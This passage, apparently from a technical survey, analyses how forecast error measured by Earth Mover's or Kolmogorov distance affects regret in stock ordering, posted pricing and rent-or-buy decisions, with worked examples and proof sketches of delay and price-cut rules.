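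Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score of this type for health officials who must divide a fixed number of units, such as ventilators, among regions. The score counts the need that goes unmet when officials follow the forecast but that a perfectly informed official would have met. In one of their examples, need in two regions follows exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, and the best division of 10 units is 2 and 8. A forecast that doubles both means leads to the same division, so it causes no extra unmet need, even though its Earth Mover's errors are 1 and 4 units, as large as the true average needs. Gerding and colleagues also scored forecasts of American COVID-19 hospital admissions around the January 2022 peak, and the ranking differed substantially from the one given by a common variant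 of the CRPS.

### Should a shop correct its order for forecast error?

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) show that a cautious seller can increase regret by choosing the order with the highest worst-case expected profit over all distributions within some distance of the forecast. In their example, a newsvendor buys papers at 0.10 and sells them at 2.00, so u is 1.90, h is 0.10 and q is 0.95. The forecast is 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The true distribution can be anywhere within a Wasserstein-2 distance (which squares each distance moved) of 10 from the forecast.

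| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Highest worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

The profit-guarding rule orders less and gains 0.21 in guaranteed profit, but if demand is high it misses many sales worth 1.90 each. The regret-guarding rule orders more, since an unsold paper costs only 0.10. If the buying price is higher, the regret-guarding order can move down instead. The plug-in regret of 6.04 is well within our guarantee of (u + h)·η, which is at most 2 × 10 = 20 because η never exceeds the Wasserstein-2 distance.

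When forecast errors are small, there is often little reason to adjust the decision for them. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that if the cost is smooth in the outcome and the plug-in decision is unique, the adjustment that minimises worst-case regret shrinks faster than the allowed error. When the cost is the squared difference between the decision and the outcome, the plug-in decision itself minimises worst-case regret, however large the allowed Wasserstein-2 error. These theorems do not cover the newsvendor cost, which has a kink where demand equals the order, but our guarantee already limits the loss from a small error.

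### Setting a price

A seller posts a price x, and a buyer buys if the item is worth at least x to them. The expected revenue per buyer is x times the chance that the buyer's value is at least x. Suppose the forecast is that every buyer values the item at exactly 1, but every buyer actually values it at 0.99. The plug-in price is 1, so nobody buys, and the seller loses the 0.99 per buyer that a price of 0.99 would have earned. The Earth Mover's distance is 0.01, and a smaller distance doesn't prevent the loss. If the true values are 0.9999, the distance is 0.0001 and the seller loses 0.9999 per buyer.

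Besbes and colleagues prove this in general. If values lie between 0 and M, then for every positive η the plug-in price can have a regret arbitrarily close to M, the most that any rule could lose, even with unlimited records.

The cost of a wrong price is very lopsided. A price 0.01 too low loses one cent per sale, while a price 0.01 too high can lose the sale. The cure is therefore to charge δ less than the plug-in price x. Picture the cheapest transport plan from the forecast to the truth, which pairs each forecast value with a true one. A buyer whom the forecast counted as willing to pay x refuses x − δ only if their value has moved down by more than δ. The average move is η, so at most a share η/δ of buyers can have moved that far. The seller therefore loses at most δ on each sale, plus a share η/δ of sales worth at most M each:

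true revenue at x − δ ≥ forecast revenue at x − δ − M·η/δ

A larger cut increases the first loss, δ, and reduces the second, M·η/δ. Their total is smallest at δ = √(M·η), where it equals 2√(M·η).

This bound compares the seller's true revenue with the forecast revenue, but regret compares it with the best possible true revenue. By the same argument with the forecast and the truth swapped, cutting the truly best price by δ shows that the best forecast revenue is at most 2√(M·η) below the best true revenue. Adding the two bounds gives a regret of at most 4√(M·η). With M = 1 and η = 0.01, the seller cuts the price by 0.10 and the regret is at most 0.40. In the example, the price becomes 0.90, every buyer accepts, and the regret is 0.09 instead of 0.99.

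The cut protects against forecast error, but it loses some sellers more than it saves. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the forecast makes each of them 0.01 too high. The plug-in price is then 0.505 instead of 0.50, and the regret is 0.000025. Cutting that price by 0.10 raises the regret to about 0.009, about 360 times as much. The cut is worthwhile when many buyers may have nearly the same limit, as with round-number budgets or a rival's posted price.

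### Drawing the price at random

Feng gets a better guarantee by randomising. For values between 0 and 1, the seller finds the price window of width t with the highest average revenue under the forecast and draws the price at random from it. Drawing from the window just below the best price, instead of charging the best price, loses at most t/2 in revenue on average.

A random price removes the jump in revenue. At a fixed price x, revenue goes from 0 to x as the buyer's value passes x. With a random price, the average revenue rises gradually as the value passes through the window, by at most 1/t per unit of value. The difference in average revenue between two windows also changes by at most 1/t per unit of value, so the forecast's error in that difference is at most η/t. The regret is therefore at most t/2 + η/t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2η), where it equals √(2η).

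For η = 0.01 the window is 0.14 wide and the guarantee is 0.14, compared with 0.40 for the fixed cut. In the example with true values of 0.99, the seller draws a price between 0.86 and 1. About 7% of draws are too high to sell, and the regret is 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a fixed price of 0.90, so a better guarantee doesn't always give a better result. Feng also accounts for limited data, and at this η using 10,000 past values as the forecast adds at most 0.035 to the guarantee.

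These results assume that the seller knows what past customers would have paid. Ordinary sales records show only whether each customer accepted the price at the time, and estimating a distribution of values from them is harder.

### Two decisions and two kinds of error

The Kolmogorov distance gives a much better guarantee for pricing. If no threshold probability is off by more than D, the chance of a sale at any price is off by at most D, and the expected revenue by at most M·D. The revenue forecasts for the plug-in price and the best price can each be off by this much, so the plug-in rule's regret is at most 2M·D.

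Besbes and colleagues compare both decisions under both kinds of error. The outcome lies between 0 and M, ε again limits the change between past and future, and the number of records is unlimited, so only that change matters. The table gives the worst-case regret for small ε, leaving out constant factors:

| Decision | Rule | Kolmogorov or total variation error of ε | Earth Mover's error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
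| Stock | Plug-in | M·ε | ε |
| Stock | Best possible | M·ε | ε |
| Price | Plug-in | M·ε | M, however small ε is |
| Price | Best possible | M·ε | √(M·ε) |

For stock, the Earth Mover's distance gives a guarantee that does not grow with the range of demand. A Kolmogorov error allows a few records to be wrong by the whole range, so its guarantee is a hundred times weaker for a shop whose demand could reach 10,000 than for a shop whose demand stops at 100. For prices, Kolmogorov error gives the better guarantee. With M = 100, a Kolmogorov error of 0.01 allows a regret of about 1, while an Earth Mover's error of 1 allows about 10 even under the best rule. That regret grows with the square root of the Earth Mover's error, so reducing it from 10 to 1 requires an error a hundred times smaller.

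A seller should therefore know which kind of error to expect before cutting prices. Besbes and colleagues show that if the forecast has only a small Kolmogorov error, the undercutting rule does worse than the plug-in rule, with a regret of order √ε instead of ε. The size of the cut also depends on ε, which the seller must supply.

### Guarding against both errors at once

Feng gives an example of a seller who cannot tell which kind of error to guard against. In the records, 40% of buyers value the item at 0.50 and 60% at 1. Either nothing has changed since then, or a third of the buyers who valued it at 1 now value it at 0.95. The second case moves 20% of the probability by 0.05, so the Earth Mover's distance between the two distributions is 0.01, while the Kolmogorov distance is 0.2.

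| Price | Revenue if nothing has changed | Revenue if some values have slipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Holding the price at 1 has a regret of 0.17 if values have slipped, and cutting it to 0.95 has a regret of 0.03 if they have not. More records would not help, because they are the same in both futures. Charging 0.95 with probability 0.85 and 1 otherwise gives the smallest worst-case regret, 0.0255 in either future. This is close to √(M·ε)/4, or 0.025 here, the lower bound that Besbes and colleagues prove for all pricing rules.

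Now suppose the seller also wants to keep the plug-in rule's guarantee that regret is at most 0.02 for Kolmogorov errors up to 0.01. The guarantee covers the case where values haven't changed, so the seller can charge 0.95 at most two-thirds of the time. The regret if values have slipped is then at least 0.17/3, or about 0.057, more than double the 0.0255.

Feng works out this trade-off for values between 0 and 1 under the interval condition from earlier, with at most 5·v^α of the future buyers in any interval of length v. The seller sets an allowance, the largest regret they will accept against Kolmogorov errors of size ε, and then seeks the smallest regret against Earth Mover's errors of the same size. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.000001, the answer is as follows, up to constant factors:

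| Allowance for Kolmogorov errors | A suitable rule | Regret under Earth Mover's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 to 0.0001 | Charge the plug-in price | About 0.01 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | Cut the price by the allowance less 2ε | Falls from about 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 0.001 or more | Draw a price at random from just below the plug-in price | About 0.001 |

In the first row the allowance is too small for a useful price cut, and the seller relies on the buyers being spread out. In the middle row the regret is about ε divided by the allowance. Beyond an allowance of about √ε, giving up more protection against Kolmogorov errors barely reduces the regret.

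The trade-off remains even if the true values have a limited density and therefore no lumps. If the density is at most 12 and the seller's allowance is a fixed multiple of ε, the regret against small Earth Mover's errors is at least 3.46·√ε. A seller who ignores Kolmogorov errors can keep that regret below about 1.42·√ε.

### A test for other decisions

To find out whether a small η guarantees a small regret for some other decision, we can check how the cost of each option depends on the outcome. If every option's cost has Lipschitz constant L, the dual formula limits the error in its expected value to L·η. The forecast can then misjudge the option it recommends by up to L·η and the best option by another L·η, so the plug-in regret is at most 2L·η, as Besbes and colleagues prove. For stock, L is the larger of u and h, so in the example with u = 9 the bound is 2 × 9 × 0.9 = 16.2.

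The test improves if we measure how steeply the difference between two decisions' costs changes with the outcome. Under the forecast, the plug-in decision costs no more on average than the truly best one. If the difference between their costs has Lipschitz constant L′, the plug-in decision costs at most L′·η more on average under the truth. For two stock orders, the difference is constant when demand is below both or above both, and changes by u + h per unit in between. So L′ is u + h, which gives the guarantee of 9 again, this time without distribution functions. Feng's comparison of price windows also uses differences.

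A cost can have no jumps but still be infinitely steep in places, which puts it between the stock and pricing cases. For example, if missing a target by t days costs √t, then moving the outcome by s days changes the cost by at most √s. The forecast's expected cost is therefore off by at most √η, and the plug-in regret is at most 2√η. This bound still shrinks to zero with η, but more slowly than the bound for stock.

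A posted price fails the test because revenue jumps by the whole price when the buyer's value passes x. The plug-in rule may still do well, but a small η no longer guarantees that it will. The loss depends on how much true probability lies near the jump.

A stock order can also fail the test if the contract contains a fixed penalty. Suppose a supplier pays a fine of 500 whenever it cannot meet demand in full, and each unsold unit costs 1. If the forecast is 40 units for certain and demand turns out to be 41, the plug-in order is 40, and a forecast error of one unit costs the supplier 500.

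The remedy is the same as for prices, but in the other direction. If the supplier orders δ more units, the true chance of a shortage is at most η/δ higher than the forecast chance at the original order. The extra stock costs at most δ, and the fine adds at most 500·η/δ on average. With η = 1, the sum of these two bounds is smallest at about 22 extra units. Ordering 62 leaves 21 unsold, so the supplier pays 21 instead of 500. The rent-or-buy cost also jumps, so it fails the test as well.

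## When to stop renting and buy: moving the threshold to absorb forecast error

Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and the forecast says the season is equally likely to last 40 days or 300 days. Renting for 40 days and then buying costs 40 in the short season and 140 in the long one, an average of 90. Buying at once costs 100 and never buying costs 170 on average, so the plug-in rule is to buy after 40 days.

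Suppose the short season really lasts 41 days. Half of the probability is one day out of place, so η is only 0.5. But the skier buys on the last morning of the short season and pays 140 whether the season is short or long. Renting for 41 days before buying would have cost 91 on average, so the regret is 49. Ignoring the forecast and buying at once would have cost 100.

Kim and Fan prove that when seasons last a whole number of days, the true expected cost of a fixed threshold is at most b·η above its forecast cost, because making a season one day longer or shorter changes what the skier pays by at most b. In the example, the cost rises by exactly this limit, 100 × 0.5 = 50, from 90 to 140. If the skier rents by the hour and the short season lasts 40 days and one hour, the limit no longer applies. η is then only about 0.02 days, but the plug-in rule still costs 140.

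Besbes and colleagues prove, in continuous time, that for small η the plug-in rule can have a regret of at least b/2, even with unlimited records. In their example, the season lasts b/2 days with probability 3/4 and is very long otherwise, but the short season is slightly longer than the records show. The skier therefore buys just before it ends and pays 3b/2 in every case, while buying at once costs b. The true regret is larger than b/2 because the best rule, which waits slightly longer, costs about 3b/4 on average.

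The regret can be close to b when the forecast is lopsided. With b = 100, suppose the forecast gives a season of one day with probability 0.99 and 1,000 days otherwise. The plug-in rule rents for one day and then buys, at an expected cost of 2 under the forecast. If the short season lasts two days instead of one, the skier pays 101, while the best rule has an expected cost of 3.

Besbes and colleagues also show that the plug-in regret is at most 2(b + η) no matter how long a season can last, whereas the seller's plug-in regret can grow with the range of values.

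### Waiting a little longer

In the first example, suppose the skier rents for 50 days instead of 40 before buying. With a true short season of 41 days, this costs 0.5 × 41 + 0.5 × 150 = 95.5, a regret of 4.5 instead of 49. Here are the expected costs for several true lengths of the short season:

| True short season | η | Best rule | Buy after 40 days | Buy after 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days, as forecast | 0 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
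| 41 days | 0.5 | 91 | 140 | 95.5 |
| 49 days | 4.5 | 99 | 140 | 99.5 |
| 51 days | 5.5 | 100 | 140 | 150 |

The delay moves the jump in cost from day 40 to day 50 but does not remove it. The short season therefore has to last 11 days longer than forecast before the skier incurs the jump, and such an error has an η of at least 5.5.

When the forecast is right, the delay costs 5. In general, waiting s days longer than the plug-in rule raises the forecast cost by at most s times the chance that the season outlasts the new threshold, here 10 × 0.5. The delay therefore adds little cost when the skier will probably never reach the threshold. In the example, it lowers the expected cost if the chance that the short season ends a day late is more than about 10%, because it saves 44.5 when that happens and costs 5 when it does not.

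The skier waits because buying too early can cost far more than waiting a little too long. Besbes and colleagues show that, whatever the true distribution, waiting s days longer adds at most s to the expected cost, because the skier pays at most s more days of rent. Buying too early can add nearly the whole price of the skis. In the example, buying after 30 days would cost 130 even with a perfect forecast. The seller in the previous section cut the price because the asymmetry ran in the opposite direction.

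### How much probability can jump over the delay

The delay works because a small η leaves little probability able to travel a long way. For any day a and any delay s > 0,

1 − F(a + s) ≤ (1 − F̂(a)) + η/s

The left-hand side is the true chance that the season lasts more than a + s days. The inequality limits it to the forecast chance of more than a days, plus η/s. Cui and Dinitz prove it from the cheapest transport plan. Consider all the probability that the plan delivers to days after a + s:

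- Some of it comes from forecast days after a. There is at most 1 − F̂(a) of that, because the forecast has no more probability there.
- The rest comes from day a or earlier, so it moves more than s days. If the amount is m, it contributes more than m·s to the plan's total cost. The total is η, so m is at most η/s.

We can also see this from the two distribution functions. Suppose F̂(a) exceeds F(a + s) by an amount g. Neither function decreases, so at every point between a and a + s, F̂ is at least F̂(a) and F is at most F(a + s). The gap between the curves is at least g over this interval of length s, so the area between them is at least g·s. The total area between them is η, so g ≤ η/s. Besbes and colleagues state the lemma in this form and use it for both pricing and ski-rental problems.

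In the example, with a = 40, s = 10 and η = 0.5, the forecast chance of more than 40 days is 0.5, so the true chance of more than 50 days is at most 0.55. The actual chance is 0.5. Because days are counted in whole numbers, the error would have to move 5% of the probability from day 40 to day 51 to add 5 percentage points, and that requires η = 0.55.

The lemma also holds with p and p̂ exchanged, because the Earth Mover's distance is the same in both directions.

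### From the lemma to a limit on regret

Write ĉ(K) for the expected cost of buying after K days if the forecast is true, and c(K) for the true expected cost. Besbes and colleagues prove that

c(K + s) ≤ ĉ(K) + s + η + b·η/s

The true cost of the delayed rule consists of the rent up to day K, the rent during the delay and the purchase. We can limit each one separately:

- The rent up to day K is a sum of chances over the days, so its true value exceeds its forecast value by at most η, the area between F and F̂.
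- The extra rent during the delay is at most s.
- The purchase costs b times the chance of outlasting day K + s. By the lemma, this is at most b times the forecast chance of outlasting day K, plus b·η/s.

In the example, the limit is 90 + 10 + 0.5 + 5 = 105.5, and the true cost is 95.5. The proof compares the delayed rule's true cost with the forecast cost of the original rule, whose threshold is s days earlier. That gap of s days absorbs the forecast error.

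The best true cost may be lower than anything the forecast promised, so a limit on regret needs a second step, as it did for prices. Let K̂ be the plug-in threshold and K* the truly best one. Applying the inequality with the forecast and the truth exchanged gives

ĉ(K* + s) ≤ c(K*) + s + η + b·η/s

So the forecast always contains a fairly good rule, namely the truly best one delayed by s days. The plug-in rule is at least as cheap under the forecast, so ĉ(K̂) ≤ ĉ(K* + s). Putting the three inequalities together,

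regret of buying after K̂ + s days ≤ 2·(s + η + b·η/s)

With b = 100, s = 10 and η = 0.5, the regret is at most 31. The actual regret is 4.5.

No skier ever carries out the second delay. It appears only in the proof, so it can have whatever length makes the limit smallest, which is √(b·η). Besbes and colleagues use this to get a slightly tighter result for any real delay s:

regret ≤ s + b·η/s + 2η + 2√(b·η)

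For the example this gives about 30.

Two plug-in rules need no delay. If never buying is cheapest under the forecast, there is no threshold to move, and the true cost of renting throughout is within η of its forecast cost. If buying at once is cheapest under the forecast and every season has at least one day, the cost is b under any distribution, so forecast error does not affect it. In both cases the regret is at most 2η + 2√(b·η). Cui and Dinitz's rule still delays the purchase in the second case, so that one rule covers every finite threshold. But a skier who is certain of a 300-day season would pay 10 more for that delay and gain no protection.

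### Choosing the delay when the error is known

A longer delay increases the term s and reduces the term b·η/s. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = √(b·η), and the regret is then at most

4√(b·η) + 2η

Besbes and colleagues propose this rule for a skier who knows η or an upper limit on it. In the example, √(100 × 0.5) is about 7, so the skier buys after 47 days. The true cost is 94 and the regret is 3, within the limit of about 29.

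The skier needs only a rough estimate of η. If the estimate is four times too large, the delay is twice the ideal length, and s + b·η/s is 2.5√(b·η) instead of 2√(b·η). An estimate four times too small gives the same sum. The limit on η from a record of past seasons is therefore accurate enough to set a useful delay, even though it was several times the likely error in the shop example.

Besbes and colleagues also prove that no rule, randomised or not, can guarantee a regret below √(b·η)/4 when η is small. They use two distributions that are exactly η apart. With b = 100 and η = 1, the first gives seasons of 45 and 300 days a probability of one half each. In the second, 10% of the probability has moved from day 45 to day 55. A forecast equal to the first is then compatible with either being the truth. The regrets are:

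| Rule | If the truth is 45 or 300 days | If 10% has moved to day 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 5 | 0 |
| Buy after 45 days | 0 | 5 |
| Buy after 55 days | 5 | 1 |

The skier's best strategy is to choose between the first two rules by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 2.5 in either case, equal to √(100 × 1)/4. The long season could last more than 300 days without changing these numbers. The delay rule's guarantee is 42, so its constant may be far from the best, but no rule can have a guarantee that shrinks faster than √η.

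### Choosing the delay when the error is unknown

Besbes and colleagues left open what a decision maker can achieve without knowing η. For the skier, Cui and Dinitz answer with a fixed delay of √b days. Putting s = √b into the limit gives

regret ≤ 2·(√b + η + √b·η)

which is at most 6√b·max(η, 1). In words, the regret is of order √b while the average error is below one day, and grows in proportion to η after that. With b = 100 the delay is 10 days, which is the delay used in the first example.

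Suppose a firm can rent a machine for 1 a day or buy it for 10,000. The two guarantees, from the formulas above, are:

| η in days | Delay if η is known | Guarantee if η is known | Guarantee with a fixed delay of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 127 | 220 |
| 1 | 100 | 402 | 402 |
| 10 | 316 | 1,285 | 2,220 |
| 25 | 500 | 2,050 | 5,250 |

The two columns agree at η = 1, because waiting √b days amounts to guessing that the error is one day. The fixed delay therefore depends on the unit of time. If the price is 100 days' rent, √b is 10 days when time is counted in days, 26 days when it is counted in weeks (√14.3 ≈ 3.8 weeks), and about two days when it is counted in hours. The delay √(b·η) does not depend on the unit, because when rent is 1 per unit of time, b and η are both amounts of time, and so is the square root of their product. A skier who has no estimate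 of η but thinks an average error of a week is more plausible than a day would do better to use η = 7 days in √(b·η) than to use √b.

The proportional growth in the last column does occur with a fixed delay. Suppose the firm's forecast is 40 or 30,000 days, equally likely. The plug-in rule buys after 40 days, and the fixed delay moves that to 140. If 10% of the total probability belongs on day 141 instead of day 40, η is 10.1 and the firm's regret is about 1,000. A firm that knew η would have waited 318 days longer than the plug-in rule, and its regret would have been about 110.

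### Why the best threshold has a quiet stretch after it

Cui and Dinitz note that their limit for the fixed delay also follows from an inequality in the appendix by Besbes and colleagues. Their own proof, which they found independently, uses a property of the forecast itself. If buying after K days is the best rule for the forecast, then for any T up to b,

forecast chance that the season ends in the T days after K ≤ (T/b) × forecast chance that it lasts beyond K

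To see why, compare buying after K days with buying after K + T days. Let m be the forecast probability that the season ends in the window between them, and R the probability that it lasts beyond K. For a season that ends in the window, waiting means never buying, which saves b and costs at most T in rent, a saving of at least b − T. For a longer season, waiting costs T extra. Since K is the best threshold, the savings cannot exceed the extra costs:

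(b − T)·m ≤ T·(R − m)

and rearranging gives m ≤ (T/b)·R.

For example, if b = 100 and some of the probability in the forecast of 40 or 300 days moves from day 300 to day 45, the plug-in rule still buys after 40 days only if day 45 holds at most 2.5%. This limit is 5% of the 0.5 chance of outlasting day 40, because the window is 5 days long and b is 100. With 2% on day 45, the expected cost is 90 for buying after 40 days and 90.5 for waiting until day 45. With 3%, waiting lowers the expected cost to 89.5, so the plug-in rule would wait.

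The forecast therefore puts at most 1/√b of its probability on the √b days just after the plug-in threshold. Cui and Dinitz follow each piece of probability in the optimal transport plan from its forecast day to its true day, and work out how much the move widens the gap between the delayed rule's cost and the best rule's. Most moves widen the gap by no more than the distance travelled, so together they add at most about η. The moves that widen it by more take a season across a threshold, which can hurt the delayed rule in two ways.

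A season that moves from the cheap side of the delayed threshold to the expensive side costs about b. If it started at or before day K̂, it moved more than √b days. At most η/√b of the probability can move that far, so these seasons add about b·η/√b = √b·η to the expected cost. If it started in the window after K̂, it may have moved only one day, but the window holds at most 1/√b of the probability, so these seasons add about √b.

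A season that the forecast ends after the truly best threshold can also end before it in reality, which makes the best rule cheaper than the forecast suggests. The probability of long moves is again at most η/√b. For short moves, Cui and Dinitz compare the plug-in rule with buying √b days after the truly best threshold. Under the forecast, buying later avoids the purchase cost in those seasons, and the plug-in rule costs no more than buying later. The loss is again of order √b. The total is √b·max(η, 1), up to a constant factor.

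### Three guarantees that no rule can give

For point forecasts, Kumar and colleagues guarantee a cost of at most the hindsight cost plus the forecast's error. The natural equivalent for distributional forecasts would be a regret of at most η, or a fixed multiple of it. Cui and Dinitz prove that this is impossible, even with an extra term that grows as b raised to a power below 1.

Their proof uses a family of seasons that differ only in when a small share of the probability falls. For b = 10,000, the season lasts 11,001 days with probability 89.98%, and the remaining 10.02% falls on a single day between day 1 and day 1,001. If the forecast puts that share on day 500, its Earth Mover's distance from every distribution in the family is at most about 50 days.

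The best rule is to rent until the short season would have ended and then buy, which avoids buying 10% of the time and saves about 1,000. But the skier does not know when the short season would end. If the skier buys after K days, with K at most 1,000, the short season may last K + 1 days, and the regret is about 1,000. If the skier waits longer or never buys, the short season may last a single day. The skier then has a 90% chance of paying rent for 1,000 extra days, for a regret of about 900. Drawing K at random does not help much, because every threshold has a regret of at least about 450 when averaged over short seasons of 1 to 1,000 days.

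A guarantee of η + √b would allow a regret of at most 150. As b grows, the family can have an η of order √b and a regret of order b^(3/4), so no constant multiple of η + √b bounds the regret. To rule out a larger power of b, Cui and Dinitz widen the range of possible days and put more probability in it.

The guarantee is possible when the true season has only one possible length. The skier draws one number at random from the forecast, treats it as a point forecast and buys at once if it is at least b. Kumar and colleagues' result shows that the regret for each draw is at most the distance between the number drawn and the true length. That distance averages η. Cui and Dinitz also give a version without randomness, whose regret is at most a constant times η.

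#### Why the guarantee cannot start at zero

A second theorem concerns very accurate forecasts. If regret is guaranteed to be at most some multiple of η, that multiple must grow in proportion to b. Such a guarantee allows no regret when the forecast is exact, so the skier has to follow a rule that is best for the forecast.

Suppose buying costs b = 100 days' rent, and the forecast is 1 day (50%), 2 days (25%), 4 days (0.6%) and 103 days (24.4%). Never buying is the cheapest rule under this forecast, at 26.16, while buying after 2 days costs 26.50. If the seasons forecast to last 4 days really last 2, buying after 2 days costs 25.90 and never buying costs 26.14, so never buying has a regret of 0.24. That is about 20 times the earth mover's distance, η = 0.006 × 2 = 0.012. As b grows, Cui and Dinitz shrink the 0.6% to roughly 1/(2b), so η falls to about 1/b while the regret stays near a quarter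 of a day's rent.

When days are counted in whole numbers, the plug-in rule has a guarantee of this form. Applying Kim and Fan's limit once to the plug-in rule and once to the best rule shows that the regret is at most 2b·η. No guarantee that vanishes with η can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When η is known to be below about 4/b, this guarantee is also better than the delay rule's, so a skier with b = 100 and η = 0.01 can trust the forecast. A skier who does not know η cannot rely on this, and the "max(η, 1)" in Cui and Dinitz's guarantee reflects the cost of waiting in case the error is larger.

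#### Why the factor is √b

The third theorem says that in a guarantee of the form "some factor times max(η, 1)", the factor cannot grow more slowly than √b. Here the proof needs only two distributions. With b = 100, the first has seasons of 1 day (50%), 10 days (10%) and 109 days (40%). In the second, the 10-day seasons last 1 day instead, so the distance between the two is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The regrets are:

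| Rule | If 10% of seasons last 10 days | If they last 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after 1 day | 5.9 | 0 |
| Buy after 11 days | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Never buy | 0 | 3.2 |

Every threshold below 10 days has a regret of at least 5.9 in the first case, and every other rule has a regret of at least 3.2 in the second. Both bounds approach √b/2 for large b. With b = 10,000 they are about 51 and 48, while the distance between the two distributions is still just under one day. The middle row is Cui and Dinitz's rule when the forecast is the second distribution, which delays the plug-in threshold of 1 day by 10 days.

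The theorem settles the factor only for guarantees of that form. None of the three theorems rules out a guarantee of order √(b·max(η, 1)) for a skier who does not know η. Like the guarantee for a known η, it would grow with the square root of a large error rather than in proportion to it. A delay fixed at √b cannot achieve this, as the example of the firm with the 10,000 machine shows.

### A threshold that can move by days

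The Earth Mover's distance suits stock orders because their cost has no jumps. The rent-or-buy cost jumps at the threshold, so the distance is useful there for a different reason. η and the threshold are both measured in days, so the skier can set the threshold s days away from the forecast season lengths. The probability that a season crosses that gap is then at most η/s, and multiplying this limit by b gives an amount of money.

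The Kolmogorov distance has no such use, because it puts no limit on how far the misplaced probability has moved. If 1% of the seasons that the forecast puts at 40 days really last 300, waiting until day 50 does nothing for them. The delay isn't needed against this error either, since a misplaced 1% can change the expected purchase cost by at most 1% of b. The trouble comes from the rent. The forecast can misjudge each day's chance of skiing by 1%, and over a long season this adds up. Besbes and colleagues compare both kinds of error for seasons of up to M days, with ε for the size of the error, unlimited records and constant factors left out:

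| Rule | Kolmogorov or total variation error of ε | Earth Mover's error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | M·ε | b, however small ε is |
| Best possible | b·ε, times at most log(1/ε) | √(b·ε) |

The plug-in rule is a poor choice in both columns here, which was not the case for stock or prices. The earlier example, in which the forecast was 10 days for certain but there was really a 1% chance of 1,010 days, shows the problem in the first column, since the regret of never buying is close to 1% of the whole range. The remedy for this error is to cap how long the skier rents, while for an Earth Mover's error it is to delay buying.

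Delaying the purchase works only if the decision maker is free to move the threshold. Suppose the shop sells skis only on the first morning and immediately after day 40. With the forecast of 40 or 300 days, the plug-in rule is still to buy after 40 days, at an expected cost of 90. If the short season lasts a minute longer than forecast, that rule costs 140, and the best rule is to buy at once for 100. A skier who buys after 40 days with probability 0.2, and at once otherwise, has an expected regret of 8 whether or not the short season runs over, and no other choice keeps the regret below 8 in both cases. If the season runs over by a second instead of a minute, η is closer to zero but the regret is still 8.

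## Limiting the damage when the size of the error is unknown

Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and a forecaster is certain that the season will last 20 days. Under that forecast, renting throughout costs 20, and no other plan costs less. A plan to buy after day 20 costs the same, because the season would end before the purchase, so the skier has no reason to plan one. The delay rule then has no purchase to postpone, and the skier never buys. If the season really lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 instead of the 100 that buying at the start would have cost, and a longer season would cost even more.

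A skier who knew η would be safe because, as Cui and Dinitz point out, the skier could compare the delay rule's guarantee with b and buy at once whenever the guarantee is larger. The problem is harder when the forecast might be very good or worthless and the skier can't tell which before the season starts.

Researchers judge rules for this case mainly by consistency, the guarantee when the forecast is exact, and robustness, the guarantee however wrong the forecast is. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use unreliable predictions, adds smoothness, which describes how the guarantee worsens as the error grows. In terms of regret, the delay rule has a consistency of order √b and no robustness. Buying at once has a robustness of b, since it always costs b, but its consistency is also about b, because it costs the same even when the forecast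 is exactly one day and correct.

### Buying when the forecast has almost run out

Cui and Dinitz's full rule keeps the delay and adds a second reason to buy:

1. Find the plug-in threshold K̂, which is infinite if the forecast favours never buying.
2. Find U, the first day after which the forecast leaves a probability of at most 1/√b.
3. Buy √b days after K̂ or √b days after U, whichever comes first.

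With b = 100, √b is 10 and 1/√b is 0.1. The forecast that the season will certainly last 20 days puts no probability after day 20, so U is 20 and the skier buys after 30 days. If the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 130, and the regret is 30 instead of 900. With the earlier forecast of 40 or 300 days, U is 300 and K̂ is 40, so the skier buys after 50 days, as under the delay rule.

If a skier is still skiing well after day U, either something rare has happened or the forecast was bad. Buying is the right protection against a bad forecast. If the forecast is good, buying is probably a waste, but the skier seldom gets that far, so it adds little to the average cost. Suppose the forecast is 20 days with probability 0.95 and 60 days otherwise. If that forecast is exact, never buying costs 22 on average and buying after 30 days costs 25.5, so the protection costs 3.5.

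In general, buying earlier than the delay rule would adds at most b, and only in seasons that outlast day U + √b. By the lemma that limits how much probability can jump over a delay, the true chance of such a season is at most 1/√b + η/√b. The extra expected cost is therefore at most

b × (1/√b + η/√b) = √b·(1 + η)

This is of the same order as the delay rule's guarantee, so the second reason to buy worsens that guarantee by only a constant factor. With b = 100, the second reason adds at most 10 if the forecast is exact and at most 20 if η is one day.

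### Why the regret now has a ceiling

However long the season lasts, a skier who buys after K days has a regret of at most K or b, whichever is larger. So a rule that always buys by some fixed day has bounded regret.

Cui and Dinitz find that day by working out what a forecast must look like for the plug-in rule to keep renting. Suppose the skier is still skiing on day L and the plug-in rule does not buy yet. Buying would cost b, so under the forecast, the expected rent from then until the plug-in threshold can be at most b. If the chance of outlasting each day stayed above half its value on day L for more than 2b days, the expected rent would exceed b. This chance must therefore halve at least once every 2b days for as long as the plug-in rule rents. Reaching 1/√b takes about ½·log₂ b halvings, so U comes after at most about b·log₂ b days. If K̂ comes before U, a similar argument shows that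 K̂ is below ½·b·ln b.

With b = 100, the halving argument allows four halvings, which limits U to 800 days. Applying the same inequality every day, instead of once per halving, lowers this limit to about b + ½·b·ln b, which is 329 days. The skier then buys after 339 days at the latest, never pays more than 439, and has a regret of at most 339 however bad the forecast is.

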